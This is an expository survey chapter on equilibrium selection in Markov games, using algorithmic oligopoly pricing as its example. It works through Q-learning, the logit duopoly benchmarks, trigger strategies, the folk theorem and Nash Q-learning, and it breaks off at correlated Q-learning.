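# Learning Nash equilibria in Markov games with several equilibria: the case of oligopoly pricing

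## Markov games, pricing games and the two benchmark prices

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that the price one sets changes what the others earn. Economists usually describe such a market by its Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each firm, such that no firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. This definition does not specify how firms come to play an equilibrium or, where a market has several, which one they will play.

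Those gaps matter more now that software sets many prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites Chen, Mislove and Wilson's finding that over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing by 2015. Some pricing programs follow fixed rules. Others learn by trial and error, testing prices and gradually favouring those that have earned more profit. If several firms in one market use learning programs, each program adapts to an environment that the others keep changing. Antitrust law mostly targets explicit agreements between competitors, so it can't easily address high prices that emerge from this process without any communication.

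### Markov games

The Markov game, which economists more often call a stochastic game, is the standard model of several decision-makers acting over time in a shared environment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces it to Shapley, who in 1953 treated two players with exactly opposed interests, and to Fink and Takahashi, who in 1964 extended it to any number of players with any mix of interests.

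A Markov game has a set of players, a finite set of states $S$ and, for each player $i$, a finite set of actions $A_i$. In every period, all players see the current state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determine each player's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the game moves to state $s'$. A discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count. At $\delta=0.95$, a reward twenty periods away counts for about 36% of the same reward today, and a constant reward received every period forever is worth twenty times a single period's reward. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of one agent planning under uncertainty, and if there is only one state, the players repeat the same one-shot game.

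A stationary policy $\pi_i$ maps the current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and does not change over time. Once every player has one, the whole future of the game follows from the starting state, and player $i$'s value is its expected discounted reward:

$$V_i(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. A profile $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game, from the starting state $s_0$, if

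$$V_i(s_0,\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;V_i(s_0,\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i .$$

The strategy profile is Markov perfect if the same inequality holds from every state in $S$. Unlike a Markov perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium may prescribe a suboptimal action in states that play never reaches, because the player loses nothing by it. Every finite Markov game has at least one Markov perfect equilibrium, a result that *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) credits to Fink, but it may have more than one.

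Computed or learned policies rarely satisfy these inequalities exactly, so it helps to measure how far they miss. Player $i$'s best-response gain is the amount it could add to its value by switching to the best policy against the others' fixed ones:

$$g_i(s,\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(s,\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(s,\pi).$$

Many authors call this exploitability. A profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no player's gain exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the smallest such $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain among the players. Some papers report the sum of the gains instead. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) warns against relying on the sum because it can stay the same while one player's gain doubles.

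The maximum in the formula covers every strategy a deviating player might use, including those that depend on the whole history, but only stationary policies need to be checked. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) point out in *Learning to Charge More* that a firm whose rivals follow fixed policies of this kind faces a Markov decision problem, in which some stationary policy is at least as good as any history-dependent one. In a small game, dynamic programming finds that policy exactly by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Anyone who can freeze the policies, switching off learning and exploration, can therefore check whether they form an equilibrium.

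### Repeated price competition as a Markov game

Suppose two firms set prices in every period and demand depends only on current prices. Nothing physical carries over between periods, so the game can be modelled with a single state. A stationary policy is then a fixed price or a fixed lottery over prices, so a firm using one cannot react to anything its rival does.

The remedy is to make last period's prices the state. With $p_t$ for the pair of prices in period $t$,

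$$s_t=p_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+1}=p_t\ \text{with certainty},\qquad \text{reward of firm } i = r_i(p_t).$$

A stationary policy is now a reaction rule that sets a firm's price this period for each pair of prices last period. Last period's prices still don't affect this period's demand. They matter to a firm only because its rival's policy may depend on them.

Calvano and colleagues give each firm 15 possible prices. With two firms and a memory of one period, there are $15\times15=225$ states, and each firm has $225\times15=3{,}375$ combinations of state and action to evaluate. Each firm has $15^{225}$ possible deterministic policies, a number with 265 digits. A memory of two periods would raise the number of states to 50,625.

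The same construction works when players remember more than one period or observe prices imperfectly. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study a repeated game in which players recall the last $L$ public signals, which may be noisy, and use this history as the state of a Markov game. They prove that a strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the repeated game after every such history if and only if it is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the Markov game from every starting state.

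Many economists use "Markov perfect" only for policies that ignore past prices, since past prices do not affect profits directly. But in a game whose state includes past prices, the term also covers policies that respond to them. Economists call an equilibrium in such policies subgame perfect in the original repeated game.

### Q-learning

To compute a best response by dynamic programming, a firm would need to know the demand function and its rival's policy. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for Markov decision processes, needs neither. The learner keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, its running estimate of the discounted value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receiving reward $r_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$, it revises the one entry it has just used:

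$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. Suppose an entry is 5.80, the firm earns 0.41, the best entry in the new state is 6.00, $\delta$ is 0.95 and $\alpha$ is 0.15. The bracket is $0.41+5.70=6.11$, and the entry rises to about 5.85. The method is slow because each update changes only one entry.

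A learner that always took the best-looking action might never find out that another one is better. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the learner picks an action at random with some probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry in the current state. (Epsilon here is the probability of experimenting, not the $\varepsilon$ of approximate equilibrium.) In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, that probability is $e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$, for a small constant $\beta$, so the firms price at random at first and almost never experiment by the end.

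Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy for a single agent in a stationary environment, under conditions on exploration and the learning rate. The simplest way to apply Q-learning to a market is to use independent learners, where each firm has its own Q-table and treats its rivals as part of the environment. But a firm's profit and next state both depend on its rival's price, so the values it is estimating keep changing while the rival revises its policy. The convergence proof relies on these values being fixed, so it does not cover two firms that learn at the same time.

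### The logit duopoly

Much of the work on learned prices uses one small market, which Calvano and colleagues took as their baseline. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each consumer buys from one of them or buys nothing, and firm $i$'s share of consumers follows the logit formula

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(v-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(v-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(v-p_2)/\mu}+e^{v_0/\mu}} .$$

Here $v=2$ is the quality of each product, $v_0=0$ is the value of the outside option, not buying, and $\mu=0.25$ measures how differentiated the products are. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes. Each unit costs $c=1$ to supply, so firm $i$ earns $r_i=(p_i-c)\,q_i$ per period.

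If the firms met only once, each would choose the price that maximises its own profit given the other's. When firm $i$ alone raises its price, its share falls at the rate $q_i(1-q_i)/\mu$. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives

$$q_i-\frac{p_i-c}{\mu}\,q_i(1-q_i)=0,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad p_i=c+\frac{\mu}{1-q_i}.$$

Both firms face the same condition, and its symmetric solution is the stage-game Nash price $p^N\approx1.473$. At a price of 1.4729, the exponential term is $e^{2.108}\approx8.235$ and each firm's share is $8.235/17.47\approx0.471$, so the condition gives back the same price, $1+0.25/0.529\approx1.473$. Each firm earns about $0.473\times0.471=0.2229$.

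A monopolist that owned both products would move the two prices together. The share of each product then falls only at the rate $q(1-2q)/\mu$, because customers no longer leave one product for the other and can only stop buying. The first-order condition becomes

$$p=c+\frac{\mu}{1-2q}.$$

This yields the monopoly price $p^M\approx1.925$. At this price the exponential term is $e^{0.3}\approx1.350$ and each share is $1.350/3.700\approx0.365$, so $1+0.25/0.270$ again gives about 1.925. Profit per firm is about 0.3375, 50% higher than at the Nash price. Consumers pay more, and the fraction who buy nothing rises from under 6% to 27%.

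The two conditions differ only in the denominator, which is the share of consumers who do not buy from the firm when it competes with a rival, including the rival's customers, but only the share who buy nothing under monopoly. The monopoly price is therefore finite only because consumers have the outside option. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes that the one-shot Nash price in this model is also unique, so the repeated game's multiple equilibria cannot come from the one-shot game with continuous prices.

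This market also provides an example of a best-response gain. If both firms charge 1.925 whatever happened last period, each has a discounted value of $0.3375/0.05=6.75$ at $\delta=0.95$. Against a rival fixed on that policy, the first-order condition gives a best price of about 1.66. This price earns 0.412 per period, and the deviator can charge it for ever because the rival never reacts. The deviator's value is about 8.23, a gain of 1.48, or 22%, so these two policies are far from equilibrium. If both firms instead charge 1.473 whatever happened, the gain is zero. For policies that react to past prices, the gain depends on what the rival charges in the state that follows a price cut.

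Later studies have kept the parameters and changed the learners, which makes their results unusually easy to compare. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) use the same market and the same two prices. Garra (2026) also uses them for agents built on language models, in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, but multiplies the quantities by 100, which scales profits without changing the prices. The benchmarks do change with the number of firms. With three firms, the Nash price falls to about 1.37 and the monopoly price rises to about 2.00 (*Faithful yet Collusive*, 2026).

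### Two scales for the outcome

The benchmarks turn an average price $\bar p$ into a position on a scale. The collusion index is

$$\frac{\bar p-p^N}{p^M-p^N},$$

so that 0 stands for the stage-game Nash price and 1 for the monopoly price. The profit gain applies the same formula to average profit per firm, $(\bar r-r^N)/(r^M-r^N)$, where $r^N$ and $r^M$ are the profits at the two benchmarks. Published work uses the letter $\Delta$ for both, and Wang and Wu give the name "collusion index" to a measure based on the profit of the worst-off firm, so a bare figure means little until one knows which scale it belongs to.

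The two scales can disagree considerably, even when both firms charge the same price:

| Common price | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.699 | 0.3039 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.100 | 0.3150 | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Profit is nearly flat around the monopoly price, so a price halfway between the two benchmarks yields 71% of the extra profit. Above the monopoly price, the collusion index keeps rising while the profit gain falls.

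Rounding adds a smaller distortion. The 15 prices in Calvano and colleagues' grid run in equal steps from slightly below $p^N$ to slightly above $p^M$, and neither benchmark is among them. The profit gain is about −2% if both firms charge the nearest grid price below $p^N$ and about 12% if both charge the nearest one above it. A small positive profit gain on this grid may therefore reflect only competitive pricing rounded up.

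A supracompetitive price is any price above $p^N$. Both scales measure only how supracompetitive prices are, despite the name of the first. Economists generally use the word collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains high prices. Two firms that have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable can score as high as two firms that collude.

Once policies can respond to past prices, the pricing game has many equilibria, from both firms charging 1.473 in every state to profiles that hold prices close to 1.925. Learning may not end at any of them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found that the best deviation against the frozen policies of Q-learners trained in this market raised profit by 17.5% on average. A study of learning in this game therefore has to ask whether the learned profile is an equilibrium and, if so, which one.

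## Why pricing games have many equilibria

The logit duopoly has a single Nash equilibrium if the two firms compete only once and can charge any price. Simulated firms usually choose from a short list of prices and compete again every period. Both changes can add equilibria, but repeated competition adds far more than the limited price list.

### Discrete prices and quantities

The effect of a grid is easiest to see in a Cournot duopoly, where firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Suppose the price net of unit cost is $9-q_1-q_2$, so that firm $i$ earns $q_i(9-q_1-q_2)$. For a given rival quantity $q_j$, this profit is a parabola in $q_i$ that peaks at $(9-q_j)/2$. If firms can produce any amount, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 3 and earn 9.

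Now suppose the firms can produce only whole units. Against a rival that produces 2, a firm's profit peaks at 3.5. Quantities 3 and 4 are equally far from the peak, so they earn the same profit, $3\times4=4\times3=12$. Against a rival that produces 4, the peak is at 2.5, and quantities 2 and 3 both earn 6. So when one firm produces 2 and the other produces 4, neither can earn more by changing its output. The game has three equilibria: (2,4), (3,3) and (4,2). Total output is 6 in all of them, so consumers pay the same price and only the split of the profit differs.

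The outer two equilibria exist only because of the ties. If the intercept were 9.1 instead of 9, the firm facing 4 would strictly prefer 3 to 2, and if it were 8.9, the firm facing 2 would strictly prefer 3 to 4. In both cases, (3,3) would be the only equilibrium.

A price grid can also create extra equilibria that don't depend on ties. With the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues use, the one-shot logit game has two equilibria, one where both firms charge about 1.466 and one where both charge about 1.505. Against a rival at 1.505, a firm earns 0.23628 by matching and 0.23621 by dropping one step. Against a rival at 1.466, it earns 0.2202 by matching and 0.2191 by going one step higher. The differences are small, but matching is strictly better in both cases, so both equilibria hold, whereas the continuous game has only one. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets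 with discrete prices* (2025) describes a similar dependence on the grid in a market with loyal and strategic customers, where the set of symmetric equilibria changes with the denomination of prices.

In the logit game, all this moves the equilibrium price by one grid step, about 0.04, which is too little to explain prices near 1.925.

### Memory and the folk theorem

Let both logit firms charge 1.925 until someone deviates, and 1.473 for ever after. Economists call this a trigger strategy. A firm's best deviation is the price cut already computed, to about 1.66, which earns about 0.412 for one period. From then on the deviator earns the stage-game Nash profit of 0.2229. Cooperation pays at least as well if

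$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;0.4117+\frac{\delta\times0.2229}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is}\qquad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}\approx0.39 .$$

At $\delta=0.95$ it isn't close. Cooperation is worth 6.75 and deviation about 4.65, against 8.23 if the rival never reacted.

The threat is credible, since both firms charging 1.473 is an equilibrium of the one-shot game and neither firm can gain by abandoning the punishment alone. And nothing in the monopoly price is special to the argument. The same calculation works for other prices:

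| Price both firms maintain | Profit per firm | Best one-period deviation | Profit from deviating | Smallest $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.699 | 0.304 | 1.57 | 0.321 | 0.17 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.39 |
| 2.100 | 0.315 | 1.72 | 0.466 | 0.62 |

At $\delta=0.95$, two firms can sustain any common price from 1.473 to 2.10 in this way, including prices so high that both would earn more if they lowered them together.

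Firms need only one period of memory to punish a deviation for ever. When the state is last period's prices, the trigger strategy is a stationary policy of charging 1.925 if both firms charged 1.925 last period, and 1.473 otherwise. After a deviation the state is something like (1.66, 1.925), so both firms charge 1.473. The next state is (1.473, 1.473), so they charge 1.473 again, and neither firm can restore the high-price state on its own. Under this single pair of policies, which is Markov perfect, the firms therefore charge 1.925 for ever if they start at (1.925, 1.925) and 1.473 for ever if they start in any other state.

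Suppose two firms could feasibly earn some pair of average profits, and each firm's profit is more than its rival could hold it down to. By the folk theorem, if the firms are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium that yields those profits. Trigger strategies are enough to prove this for profits above the one-shot Nash level, but the full result needs harsher punishments.

Some economists regard this abundance as a defect of the theory. Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, object that a firm in such an equilibrium bases its price on past prices only because its rival does. They add that such collusion unravels if the game has a known last period, however distant, at least where the one-shot equilibrium is unique. And a firm that deviated might persuade its rival to end an otherwise endless price war, in which case the threat of one would not deter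 deviation.

These objections have less force against software. A Q-learner whose state includes last period's prices conditions on them by construction, whether or not its rival does, and it cannot talk to its rival. It can represent the trigger policies, so they are part of the game it plays, though it may never learn them.

### The smallest complete case

The equilibria can be listed if each firm has only two prices, but with 15 prices each firm has too many policies. Suppose each of two firms facing logit demand can charge only 1.925 ("cooperate") or 1.473 ("defect"). If both cooperate, each earns $R=0.3375$, and if both defect, each earns $P=0.2229$. If only one defects, it earns $T=0.368$ and its rival earns $S=0.118$. This is a prisoner's dilemma because $T>R>P>S$, so each firm earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

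With a memory of one period there are four states and therefore $2^4=16$ deterministic policies. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, went through all 16 and checked whether each is a best response to itself in every state. For general payoffs with $2R>T+S$, three pass:

| Policy | Cooperates after | Condition | Logit prices |
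|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | nothing | none | every $\delta$ |
| Grim trigger | mutual cooperation | $\delta>\frac{T-R}{T-P}$ | $\delta>0.21$ |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | mutual cooperation or mutual defection | $2R>T+P$ and $\delta>\frac{T-R}{R-P}$ | $\delta>0.27$ |

Always defect is an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a firm whose rival never reacts does best by taking the higher profit today. Grim trigger, the strategy from the previous section, has a lower threshold here (0.21 instead of 0.39) because a deviator can no longer choose the more profitable price of 1.66.

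Under win-stay, lose-shift, punishment lasts only one period. After one firm defects alone, both firms defect once, and this mutual defection leads them to cooperate again. The defector earns $T$ and then $P$ instead of $R$ twice, so defecting is unprofitable if $R+\delta R>T+\delta P$, which rearranges to the condition in the table. A firm can be patient enough only if the threshold is below 1, which requires $2R>T+P$. Firms must be more patient to sustain cooperation when the punishment is milder.

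The list does not include tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last action. Against a tit-for-tat rival that has just cooperated, a firm can either cooperate from now on or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Cooperating is worth more if $R(1+\delta)>T+\delta S$.

Under tit-for-tat, a firm cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after a period in which it cooperated and its rival defected. In both states the firm cooperated last period, so a tit-for-tat rival will cooperate this period, and the same action is best in both by the comparison above. Because tit-for-tat prescribes a different action in each state, it can be optimal only if the two actions have exactly equal payoffs.

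Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, give the same three profiles as the only possible equilibria among all 256 pairs of policies. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, show that how fast learning programs revise their policies can change which equilibrium a pair of them settles on, without changing the set of equilibria.

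All three strategy pairs remain equilibria when the firms can remember further back, because a firm whose rival conditions only on the last period has a best reply that does the same. Longer memory may also add new equilibria. With two periods of memory, there are 16 states and each firm has 65,536 deterministic policies, and *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) reports equilibria among those.

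### Alternating moves

One might hope to restore a unique prediction by allowing firms to react only to things that affect profit directly. Maskin and Tirole tested this idea on a duopoly with identical products, where the cheaper firm serves the whole market and equal prices split it. The firms take turns. Each price stays in force for two periods, so when a firm moves, its rival's current price is a fact that affects its profit. A strategy is a reaction to that one number. (Klein later let Q-learning programs compete under this timing.)

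Their example has demand $1-p$, no production costs and seven possible prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Total profit at these prices is proportional to 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so the monopoly price is 1/2. For discount factors close to 1, both of the following reaction rules are Markov perfect equilibria when both firms use them:

| Rival's current price | Reaction, constant price | Reaction, price cycle |
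|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 or 1/2, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

Under the first rule, the price reaches 1/2 and stays there, and each firm earns 4.5 per period. A firm that undercuts to 1/3 takes the whole market and earns 8, but its rival replies with 1/6 and the firm earns nothing in the next period. It can then do no better than return to 1/2, which means another period without sales. Over the three periods it earns 8, compared with 13.5 if it had stayed at 1/2. Maskin and Tirole call such a constant price focal. They link it to the old idea of a kinked demand curve, in which rivals follow price cuts but not price increases.

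Under the second rule, the firms undercut each other step by step until the price is zero. Each then waits for the other to raise its price first, because the firm that does so can be profitably undercut by its rival. Eventually one firm raises its price to 5/6 and the undercutting starts again. This is an Edgeworth cycle, and *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) lists the random timing of the large increases as one of its defining properties. A very patient firm earns an average of 14 every six periods, or about 2.3 per period, roughly half of what it would earn at the constant price. Each firm undercuts because it correctly expects the other to do the same.

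The general results allow nearly as wide a range of equilibria. With a fine price grid and little discounting, a cycle equilibrium always exists. A price below the monopoly price can be focal if it yields at least about four sevenths of monopoly profit, and a price above it can be focal if it yields at least about two thirds. With demand $1-p$, focal prices can range from about 0.17 to 0.79. Competitive prices are ruled out, since each firm earns at least about a quarter of monopoly profit in any symmetric equilibrium. Restricting strategies to payoff-relevant states therefore removes the least profitable equilibria but still leaves a wide range of prices.

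Maskin and Tirole narrow the set of equilibria to one symmetric equilibrium, with the monopoly price as the focal price, by discarding any equilibrium in which, at some price, both firms would prefer to switch to another equilibrium. This requirement is plausible for executives who can negotiate, but harder to justify for two programs that can't.

### States that affect profits

In many markets, firms build capacity, gain experience or leave the industry, and these changes determine what firms can earn later. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) surveys the models that economists fit to such industries. Strategies in these models depend only on payoff-relevant states. This restriction substantially reduces the number of equilibria, but a typical model still has several for given parameters.

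Learning by doing is a standard example. Each sale adds to a firm's experience and lowers its future costs, so a low price today is partly an investment. The value of that investment depends on how the rival will price once one firm is ahead. If both firms expect aggressive pricing whenever they are level, a lead is valuable and they cut prices to gain it. If they expect mild pricing, they have less reason to do so. Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010) computed equilibria of a model in which firms both gain and lose experience, and found several for the same parameters that differed in pricing and market concentration.

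A routine that updates strategies until they stop changing returns one equilibrium and does not show whether others exist. Homotopy methods start from one known equilibrium and follow it as a parameter, such as the rate of forgetting, changes gradually. The path can bend back on itself, and if it passes the same parameter value three times, the model has at least three equilibria at that value. These methods can still miss an equilibrium on a separate path. A complete list is possible only in special classes of games, such as those in which the state can move forward but never back.

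*Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) instead restricts the strategies. Its firms pay to enter a market, improve their technology at random, and can leave permanently. Several equilibria can arise when two unequal firms would both lose money if they stayed together, but either would profit alone. Suppose staying alone is worth 3 to the stronger firm and 2 to the weaker, staying together costs each firm 1, and leaving is worth 0. In one equilibrium the stronger firm stays and the weaker leaves, and in another the reverse happens. In a third, both firms randomise. The stronger firm then leaves with probability 1/3 and the weaker with probability 1/4, so the stronger firm is more likely to leave.

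Abbring and colleagues keep only symmetric equilibria in which a stronger firm never leaves while a weaker one stays. They prove that such an equilibrium exists and, if entry is costly, that all such equilibria lead to the same evolution of technologies and market conditions. Computing one in their main example takes about ten seconds. They justify the restriction on the grounds that more profitable firms survive more often in the data and that a social planner would never keep a weaker firm over a stronger one. These are reasons to study this equilibrium, but they don't show how firms would reach it. The result is also limited to decisions to stay or leave, with at most two firms, and gives little information about firms that choose prices and react to past ones.

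### What follows for prediction

With so many equilibria, knowing that firms play one of them does not determine the price. In the logit duopoly at $\delta=0.95$, any price from 1.473 to 1.925 is consistent with equilibrium. It is also harder to predict how prices respond when the market changes. Suppose demand falls in Maskin and Tirole's market, so that the monopoly price drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If the firms keep to their old reactions, the price may stay at 1/2, because each fears that a cut would start a price war. If they move to the new equilibrium that both prefer, the price falls at once. Economists who estimate such models often assume that firms in similar markets all play the same equilibrium. This helps them fit the data but does not determine which equilibrium firms would play after a merger or a new rule.

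Firms that have to find an equilibrium by themselves may also aim for different ones. In the Cournot game on whole units, suppose firm 1 aims for (4,2) and firm 2 for (2,4), each hoping for the larger share. Both then produce 4 and earn 4, less than either would earn in any of the three equilibria. If instead each expects to be the smaller firm, both produce 2 and earn 10, more than the 9 each would earn at (3,3). The price net of cost is then 5, compared with 3 in every equilibrium. Each firm's output is part of some equilibrium, but (2,2) is not an equilibrium, since either firm could raise its profit to 12 by producing more.

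## Nash Q-learning and the problem of agreeing on an equilibrium

One family of algorithms is meant to keep firms from aiming for different equilibria by building an equilibrium into the learning rule. An ordinary Q-learner values the next state by its own highest Q-value there, as if it alone chose the outcome. These algorithms instead use what the agent would earn from that state if everyone played an equilibrium, which works only if all the agents select the same one.

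### The update

The best-known of these algorithms is Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman, in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003), proposed for games where interests may partly conflict. Each agent keeps one table $Q_j(s,a)$ for every agent $j$, including itself. A table has an entry for each state and each joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. After every period, the agent observes all the actions, all the rewards and the new state $s'$. It then treats the entries for $s'$ as the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game, in which agent $j$ receives $Q_j(s',a)$ if the agents choose $a$. It solves this game for a Nash equilibrium, writes $\text{Nash}_j$ for agent $j$'s payoff in it, and revises the entry for the state and joint action that have just occurred:

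$$Q_j(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_j+\delta\,\text{Nash}_j\big(Q_1(s'),\dots,Q_n(s')\big)\right].$$

With a single agent, the Nash payoff is the highest entry, and the formula is ordinary Q-learning.

Nash Q-learning needs much more memory, information and computation than independent learning. In the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, each firm would keep two tables of $225\times225=50{,}625$ entries, whereas an independent learner keeps 3,375 entries in total. Each firm also has to observe its rival's profit, which competitors rarely disclose, and solve a game at every step, which is hard if the game is large.

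### When the values converge

Hu and Wellman proved that the tables converge to equilibrium values if the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often, the learning rate falls suitably, and the stage games met during learning either all have a global optimum or all have a saddle point. A global optimum is a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff in the whole game. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium at which no agent loses if another deviates. In their updates, the agents must also all use the kind of equilibrium that the stage games share.

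The proof depends on errors shrinking with each update. At a global optimum, each agent's Nash payoff is the largest entry in its table. If no entry is wrong by more than $d$, neither is the largest entry, and discounting reduces this bound to $\delta d$. Repeated updates therefore shrink the error towards zero. A similar argument works for saddle points, because all saddle points of a game have the same value.

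This argument fails when the equilibria have different values. In the Cournot game on whole units, firm 1 earns 6, 9 or 12 depending on the equilibrium. The equilibrium worth 12 exists only because of a tie, so an arbitrarily small error in the estimated profits can eliminate it and reduce firm 1's value to 9.

Few games meet the conditions. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the conditions must hold for all the intermediate tables as well as the final ones, which is very unlikely and hard to check in advance. The one-shot logit game on 15 prices meets neither condition. It has no global optimum because each firm earns most when its rival charges much more than it does, and it has no saddle point because the rival can always hurt a firm by charging the lowest price on the grid.

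The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two games in which two players cross a small grid, and the stage games in both violated the conditions. Nash Q-learning converged in every trial of the first game, which has a unique set of equilibrium values. Rawat reports that independent Q-learners converged in only 20% of trials of that game. The second game has three different sets of equilibrium values, and Nash Q-learning converged in 68–90% of trials.

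### Two firms, two equilibria

A small coordination game shows what goes wrong. In each period, two firms choose between technical standards A and B. If both choose A, firm 1 earns 2 and firm 2 earns 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, nobody buys and both earn 0. Both (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria, and the game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point.

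Suppose each firm solves the game for the equilibrium it prefers. With $\delta=0.95$, firm 1 values the future at $2/0.05=40$ for itself and 20 for its rival, and firm 2 does the opposite. Their tables converge to these values:

| Joint choice | Firm 1's tables: value to firm 1, firm 2 | Firm 2's tables: value to firm 1, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 40, 20 | 21, 39 |
| Both B | 39, 21 | 20, 40 |
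| Different | 38, 19 | 19, 38 |

The firms have seen the same choices and profits, yet their estimates of the same quantities differ by a factor of almost two. If they act on these tables, firm 1 chooses A, firm 2 chooses B, and both earn nothing forever. More experience does not help, because the update never compares the assumed future profits with the profits that actually follow. After a mismatch, firm 1 computes a target of $0+0.95\times40=38$, which is already the entry in its table.

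The problem can arise even when the agents' interests coincide. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that if all agents share one payoff, a central planner can treat the game as a single-agent problem over joint actions. This preserves the optimal value, but when several joint actions are optimal, it discards the information about which one each agent will play its part in. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the players need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and ask why anyone who already had one would use learning to coordinate.

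### A common selection rule

The simplest oracle is a rule that every agent applies to every stage game. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) selects the equilibrium with the highest total of the agents' expected Q-values. It proves convergence for finite-horizon games, where values settle from the last period backwards, provided that small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the selected values. The paper notes that a high total can hide a low value for some agents. Totals can also tie, as they do at 3 in both equilibria of the standards game and at 18 in all three Cournot equilibria, so the agents then need a further rule to choose among them.

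A common rule for selecting equilibria can rule out collusive pricing even if its designer didn't intend that. In the earlier example, two logit firms can charge only 1.925 or 1.473, and the state is last period's prices. Given the prices the firms choose now, the state affects neither this period's profits nor the next state. If learning converges, the joint-action values are therefore the same in every state, and a rule that depends only on those values picks the same equilibrium throughout. Today's prices then have no effect on future profits, so the stage game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a constant added to each payoff. Its only equilibrium is for both firms to charge 1.473, so even a rule that always picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff selects it.

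Trigger strategies can survive only if the rule also depends on the state, for example by selecting the high-price equilibrium after both firms charged 1.925 and the low-price one after anything else. The stage game then has these values:

| | Firm 2 charges 1.925 | Firm 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 1.925 | 6.75, 6.75 | 4.35, 4.60 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.473 | 4.60, 4.35 | 4.46, 4.46 |

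This is a coordination game in which both firms charging 1.925 is a global optimum and both charging 1.473 is a saddle point. The game therefore satisfies both of Hu and Wellman's conditions, but the two equilibria have different values. The rule has to specify which equilibrium to use in each state, so whoever writes the rule also chooses the price.

### Correlated equilibria and efficient outcomes

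Greenwald and Hall's correlated Q-learning (2003) replaces the Nash equilibrium in the update with a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. In the standards game, the referee could toss a coin between (A,A) and (B,B), which gives each firm 1.5 on average.

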